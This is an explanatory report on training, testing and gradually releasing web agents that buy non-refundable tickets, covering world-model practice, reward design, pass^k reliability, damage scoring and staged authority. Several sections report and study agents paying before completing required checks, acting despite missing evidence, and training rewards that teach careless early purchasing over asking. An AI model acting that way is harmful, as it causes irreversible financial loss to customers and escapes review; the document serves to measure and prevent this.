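An agent can also learn from its own actions without a score. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with expert demonstrations. At each step, the agent tries its own alternatives to the expert's action and records what happens. A flight-booking agent might enter an invalid date and see the error message.

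Two methods use these records. One trains the model to predict the result of each action before it learns to imitate the expert. The other has the model explain, from the two results, why the expert's action was better, and trains it on the explanation. In WebShop, three small models that only imitated the expert succeeded on 42% to 52% of tasks. With the better of the two methods, they succeeded on 59% to 62%. Prediction training with one eighth of the demonstrations beat plain imitation with all of them.

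They also used the same alternatives as the rejected actions in DPO pairs. This raised one model from 47.3% to 53.1%, compared with 58.6% from predicting results, but DPO training collapsed soon afterwards. An alternative may be just as good as the expert's action, in which case a DPO pair teaches the model to avoid something harmless. This is one reason to prefer prediction, since the recorded result is correct even then.

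Somebody still has to carry out the alternatives. If one of them is "Pay", the program needs a copy in which to press it.

### Practising on generated pages

A world model can take the place of the website during training, as it can during planning. Chen and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on recorded interactions to predict both the next page and whether the task had succeeded. Before predicting, it looks up similar recorded steps and reasons about what the action would do. The agent then practises entirely on these predictions, in a system called DreamGym. With GRPO and Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

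| Steps in the original environment during reinforcement learning | WebShop | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 65.0% | 6.1% |
| None, only predictions | 63.9% | 9.1% |
| Predictions first, then 5,000 | 75.0% | 9.7% |

In WebShop, practising on predictions worked about as well as 80,000 steps in the shop itself, and practising on them before training in the shop worked better than either alone. The WebArena-Lite gain is about five tasks out of 165. Success rates there are above 30% in the paper's text, but 9% to 15% in its table for agents that practised only on predictions. Skills carried over between the two web environments but not to a simulated household, which was too different.

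*WebEvolver* (2025) trains a world model alongside the agent. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this model as acting as a virtual web server. *DynaWeb* (2026) trains one world model for replica sites and another for live sites.

DreamGym's world model also assigns the rewards, which is risky for purchases. If it is as optimistic as Xiao and colleagues' model and confirms the right ticket whenever the agent pays, training will reinforce paying early. An agent can reasonably learn to search and fill in forms on generated pages, but the payment step needs a copy with real booking rules and an order record.

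### Learning without resets

When nobody can reset the environment, an agent can learn to do so by alternating between training on the task and training to restore the starting state. A robot might learn to put a peg into a hole and to take it out again, so that it can keep practicing without a person. The robot also estimates how likely it is to succeed in restoring the starting state from its current state. If that estimate falls too low, it stops the task and returns to the starting state before it gets stuck.

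This could work for a web agent that adds tickets to a basket and removes them, or creates calendar entries and deletes them. It fails for a non-refundable $200 ticket, because the agent can't get the money back. The safety check would correctly forbid every purchase, so the agent would never practise buying. Relaxing the check would mean paying $200 per attempt. Even if tickets could be cancelled for a $60 fee, 5,000 practice purchases would cost $300,000. An agent could learn the steps up to the payment page this way, if the site allows it and the practice doesn't hold seats that other people want, but it would have to learn the remaining steps in a practice copy.

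### What changes on the real site

Four agents that *WebHarbor* tested on both the live sites and their copies scored 4 to 19 points higher in the copies, but their ranking stayed the same. Some of the gap arose because bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, and 22% of WebVoyager tasks were out of date. An operator can therefore use a copy to choose between agents, but should expect a lower success rate on the live site.

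The live results provide very little evidence about how well the agents handle purchases. Of the 139 Online-Mind2Web tasks that were valid for all three agents in WebHarbor's comparison, 128 only required finding information.

Copies also leave out things that matter when an agent buys something. WebHarbor replaces some live content, such as real-time tickers, with fixed substitutes. If the fare in the copy never changes between the results page and checkout, checking it again wastes a step, so training may teach the agent to stop checking. The operator can add such events to some attempts by raising the fare, selling the last seat, putting a ticket in the basket beforehand, or dropping the connection just after payment. The agent then earns the full score only if it notices what happened.

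### Whether free resets make an agent careless

The usual scoring gives the agent no reason to be careful, because a wrong ticket and an unfinished task both score 0, and the next reset removes the ticket. Suppose the agent makes five attempts at a vague request. One buys the right ticket, three buy the wrong one, and one stops to ask the customer. The table compares the usual scoring with one in which a wrong ticket scores $-4$, because the $200 loss from a wrong ticket in earlier examples was four times the $50 value of a right one.

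| Attempt | Advantage if a wrong ticket scores 0 | Advantage if a wrong ticket scores −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the right ticket | +2.00 | +1.44 |
| Buys the wrong ticket (three attempts) | −0.50 | −0.81 |
| Stops to ask | −0.50 | +0.99 |

With the first scoring, training discourages asking as much as it discourages buying the wrong ticket, so buying is worthwhile if there is any chance the ticket is right. With the second, buying without asking is worthwhile only if that chance is above 80%.

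The agent can't learn to stop from the penalty if it never stops in any of its attempts. Guan and colleagues found this problem with "next page". The training data should therefore include some attempts in which the agent stops and asks. The verifier should also penalise every wrong ticket in the account, even if the right one is there too.

The results above don't show how much carelessness this causes in practice, because they are success rates and average rewards, which don't count unwanted purchases separately. WebHarbor warns that strong performance in its copies doesn't guarantee safe behaviour on live sites, and Chae and colleagues recommend explicit safety evaluations before any real use. Until operators have measured how careful their own agent is with payments, they should assume that training hasn't made it careful and keep the approval step in place.

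## Testing an agent that will get only one attempt

Most published scores don't show how careful an agent is with payments, because they count only successes, and buying the wrong ticket scores the same as not finishing the task. An agent that pays for a non-refundable ticket gets no second attempt, so its operator needs to know how often the first attempt goes wrong and how much those mistakes cost.

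### Succeeding every time

As the number of attempts $k$ grows, an agent becomes more likely to succeed at least once but less likely to succeed every time. An agent with an 80% chance of getting any given booking right is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight independent attempts. Its chance of succeeding in all eight is only $0.8^8$, or 17%.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced the all-$k$ measure, written pass^k, for customer service agents. In their benchmark, a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and a program compares the final database with the one correct result. For a task with $c$ successes in $n$ recorded runs, they estimate pass^k as

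$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and then average over tasks. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of shop tasks in one attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the agent must have been dependable on some tasks and poor at others.

Estimating pass^8, the chance that eight runs of a task all succeed, requires many runs per task. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of eight successes in ten runs, for which the formula gives a pass^8 of 2.2%, far below the 17% expected for a task with a true success rate of 80%. With ten runs, the estimate for one task can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. Over many tasks with an 80% success rate, these estimates average out to 17%, but the estimate for a single task is very unreliable.

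Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing bookings and processing refunds. These are three of them:

| Model | Success in one attempt | Success in all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Qwen solved 89% of the tasks at least once. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a gap like this can be a reason to train the agent further, but doesn't predict how well it will do afterwards.

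The middle column is relevant to a customer who gets one attempt, and the last column to an operator deciding which tasks to give the agent. Opus 5 completed almost half of the tasks every time, so an operator who could recognise those tasks in advance could leave them to the agent and give the rest to a person. One run per task isn't enough to identify them. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks passed at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them passed all five.

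### Scoring the damage

Li and colleagues' program also compares the records before and after each run. It fails the run if any change is wrong, missing or extra, so it catches a second ticket or an edit to another customer's booking. A comparison of records can still miss errors. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can reach the right final database without first getting the customer confirmation that the shop's rules require.

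An operator with a practice copy can score each run like this:

1. Save the full state before the run, including orders, payments, outgoing messages and files.
2. List everything that differs afterwards, whether or not the task mentioned it.
3. Mark each harmful change, including duplicates of correct actions.
4. Search the log for actions that lacked the required approval, even if they turned out well.
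5. Multiply each harmful change by what it would cost on the live site.

Here are two invented agents, each with 1,000 bookings of non-refundable $200 tickets. As before, the right ticket is worth $50 more than no ticket.

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right ticket, bought once | 900 | 840 |
| Right ticket, bought twice | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong ticket | 70 | 20 |
| No purchase | 10 | 140 |
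| Customers with the right ticket | 92% | 84% |
| Loss from wrong and duplicate tickets | $18,000 | $4,000 |
| Value of right tickets minus that loss | $28,000 | $38,000 |

Agent A would rank first on an ordinary leaderboard, but it causes more than four times the loss. Its 80 extra successes are worth $4,000, and its 70 extra bad purchases cost $14,000. Agent A is the better choice only if a bad purchase costs less than about $57, as it might when the airline allows free cancellation.

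Published failure counts can't replace this calculation. Li and colleagues attributed only 2% of Opus 5's failures to a wrong change in the records, and 96% to trouble with tools, such as failing to recover from an error message. But each failed run gets only one label, so a run labeled as tool trouble may also have left a wrong change in the records.

The scoring should also cover limits that the customer never states. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) includes 205 scenarios, 56 of them about irreversible harm. For example, an agent asked to delete old documents to free up space should spare files that have no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of all 205 scenarios. This figure understates how well agents would do on ordinary requests, because the test includes only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed.

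### Acting before checking

An agent can also buy the right ticket by luck, without having read the fare conditions. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, test for this with SafeActBench, a set of 656 simulated cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. In 86 cases, the agent only judges whether a proposed action should go ahead. In the other 570, it has to look up the facts itself:

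- in 175 cases, it should investigate and then do nothing;
- in 131, it should take one action;
- in 264, it should take several actions, some of which depend on earlier ones.

A program checks the log as well as the result. For example, before refunding a duplicate charge, the agent must establish that this particular charge is a duplicate and refundable, and find its amount. Reading the same amount on a different charge doesn't count. An agent that makes the right refund without these checks fails the case.

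Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent), for a total of ten configurations. They ran every case three times. The table shows each model in the harness associated with it. The last column covers only the single-action cases and gives the percentage of runs in which the agent acted before finishing the required checks, out of the runs in which it acted at all.

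| Model | Judged a proposed action correctly | Investigated, then did nothing | Checked, then took the one right action | Acted too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7% | 63.4% | 60.3% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5% | 65.7% | 52.7% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.5% | 49.1% | 61.1% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9% | 72.6% | 58.8% | 37.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.7% | 34.3% | 32.1% | 66.9% |

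When the agents finished their checks before acting, nine of the ten configurations completed the single-action cases at least 93% of the time. Most failures therefore came from investigating too little.

The columns cover different cases, so Lin and colleagues also gave three configurations the same 100 cases in both forms. The agents judged 95% to 99% of the actions correctly on paper, but completed only 28% to 52% of the cases when they had to do the work. A failed case doesn't necessarily mean that the agent would have done the wrong thing, because skipping a single required check was enough to fail. On paper, the agents received all the evidence and a valid action. In a second comparison, the agents received a proposed action in both forms, and only the decision counted. Of the six configurations with complete results, five did better on paper, by 5 to 22 points, and one did 10 points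 worse.

In another experiment, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases, and three configurations still acted about half the time. Explicitly warning them that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe made no clear difference. An operator can run the same test by removing the fare conditions from the practice copy and counting how often the agent pays anyway. If it often does, the program that holds the payment credentials should refuse to pay until the log shows that the agent has read the conditions for that flight.

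### How many test bookings a claim needs

If the true rate of harmful errors is $r$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent bookings is $(1-r)^n$. For a rate of 1% and 300 bookings, that is 4.9%. An operator who sees no harmful error in 300 independent bookings can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For other numbers of bookings, the limit is roughly $3/n$:

| Bookings without a harmful error | Error rate is probably below | Average loss on $200 tickets is probably below |
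|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | $20 |
| 100 | 3% | $6 |
| 300 | 1% | $2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $0.20 |

If each question costs $2 and customers catch every mistake, an agent needs 99% accuracy to buy without asking. A test of 300 bookings with no errors is just enough to support that figure.

Many good agents would fail this test. An agent with an error rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of getting through 300 bookings without an error. An operator who wants to allow one error has to plan for 473 bookings from the start. If the operator instead stopped at 300 when there were no errors and continued to 473 only after one error, an agent with a 1% error rate would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

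The bookings also have to be independent. Running 30 bookings ten times each gives 300 runs, but agents often repeat their mistakes, so those runs may provide little more information than 30 would. For this purpose, running 300 different bookings once each is much better. If the operator changes the agent after a failure, the next test needs new bookings, because the change may only work on the old ones.

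### When the test is unlike the real task

The 1% limit applies only to bookings like those in the test. Suppose the test contains no vague dates, but 10% of real customers say something like "next Friday" and the agent misreads half of those requests. It can pass all 300 test bookings and still buy the wrong ticket for 5% of real customers, at an average loss of $10 per booking. Adding a few vague requests to the test helps find the problem, but it takes 300 vague requests to show that the error rate on them is below 1%.

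Tests on simulated customers can miss this kind of error. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer support agents on simulated customers before real ones. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of real conversations, but in only 22% of simulated ones. An agent tested on these wordier customers may get little practice with vague requests.

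The simulation was still useful for choosing between agents. It correctly identified the best and worst of four versions of the agent, although four are too few to establish how well simulated scores predict real ones. Nubank later used it to pick a new model, which raised the share of customers served without human help by 8.8 percentage points in a live test. But the simulation returned made-up responses instead of running any tool that changes records, so it couldn't show whether an agent would leave unwanted changes in the bank's systems.

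### Building a test from a real attempt

In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) built a simulated test from the record of one real attempt. In October 2026, they had GPT-6.1 Sol manage two workers in Cairo by chat, with 7,000 Egyptian pounds to build as many USB desk lamps as it could. After five shifts, it had two lamps. Its design needed phone stands, but it had bought only one of the five a shop had and never got the other four.

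They turned the first two shifts into a test:

1. They copied what the workers had seen, such as shops, stock and prices, into a file of facts.
2. For things nobody had seen, such as the stock of other shops, they drew values from plausible ranges, with new values for each version of the test.
3. They counted how often things went wrong for reasons outside the agent's control. When a worker first asked a shop for an item, for example, the shop didn't have the right kind or enough of it in 12 of 19 cases.
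4. A language model played the workers, the shops and the city, using the facts and these rates. A separate program kept track of time and money and decided when a worker made a mistake, because the model on its own produced only minor ones.
5. Another model read each run and looked for simulator errors that might have changed the score.

In the final version of the test, GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamps without advice. It again turned down stands it needed or stopped looking for parts too soon. With a page of advice on where to buy parts and who could wire them, it delivered an average of 9.2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.2 without the advice and 4.6 with it.

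Ahmed and Khalil acknowledge that some of the resemblance to the real attempt is built in, since stands are scarce in the simulation too. The audits found one run in ten where a simulator error plausibly changed the score. But the auditors compared each run with the file of facts, so they couldn't detect mistakes in the file itself. For example, real technicians missed three of five promised times, while the simulated technicians who did the wiring kept all 20. Ahmed and Khalil have no evidence that test scores predict how an agent would do with real workers.

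An operator could do the same with a booking that went wrong. The record supplies the customer's exact words, the fares and when the page timed out, and past bookings show how often flights sell out or confirmations get lost. The operator can then test a fix many times without buying another ticket. An ordinary database should store the orders and payments, since a language model might lose track of them.

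### Releasing the agent in stages

Some errors will appear only with real customers, so the agent should get its authority in steps. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends a "shadow mode", in which the agent works without side effects, before a small live release. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) has a shadow mode too, followed by a trial in which people review every result. It lists evidence to collect, such as how often people overrule the agent, but leaves the thresholds to the operator. For non-refundable $200 tickets, they might be:

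| Stage | What the agent does | When it can move on |
|---|---|---|
| Practice copy | Buys tickets in the copy | No harmful change in 300 different bookings, including vague requests, changed fares and lost confirmations |
| Observation only | Works out what to buy for real customers, while a person makes the booking | No wrong choice in 75 requests |
| Approved actions | Pays after a person approves | No wrong proposal in 300 purchases, and reviewers reliably catch planted errors |
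| Limited autonomy | Pays without asking, for familiar kinds of request and under a spending cap | It stays here only while checks of past orders show an error rate below 1% |

The second threshold is lower because a person will still check each purchase in the next stage. With no wrong choice in 75 requests, the error rate is probably below 4%. If reviewers catch 76% of wrong purchases, as they did with the best display in Hossain and colleagues' study, the average loss is below about $2 per booking.

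An agent that never buys anything would pass every stage, so the operator also needs to require a minimum share of completed bookings. The tests in the copy are still necessary because the agent never pays while it is only observing, so the operator can't learn from that stage whether it would pay twice after a timeout.

In the third stage, the operator should count the agent's errors before reviewers correct them. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) warns that a low correction rate may mean that reviewers have stopped checking carefully. In its scheme, an agent needs both good results and a person's authorisation to gain authority, but loses authority automatically when quality falls. The scheme grants authority separately for each skill, so a booking agent could buy refundable tickets on its own long before it can buy non-refundable ones.

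*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) recommends withdrawing an agent's authority when its working conditions change materially. A redesigned checkout page or a new model should count as such a change, even if the new model has better benchmark scores.

Some operators may never use the last stage for non-refundable tickets. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance from a Singapore government agency, lists payments among the irreversible actions that can call for human approval. The agent from the running example almost certainly wouldn't reach that stage anyway, because it gets one booking in five wrong and so has about a 99% chance of failing the first stage within 20 bookings.
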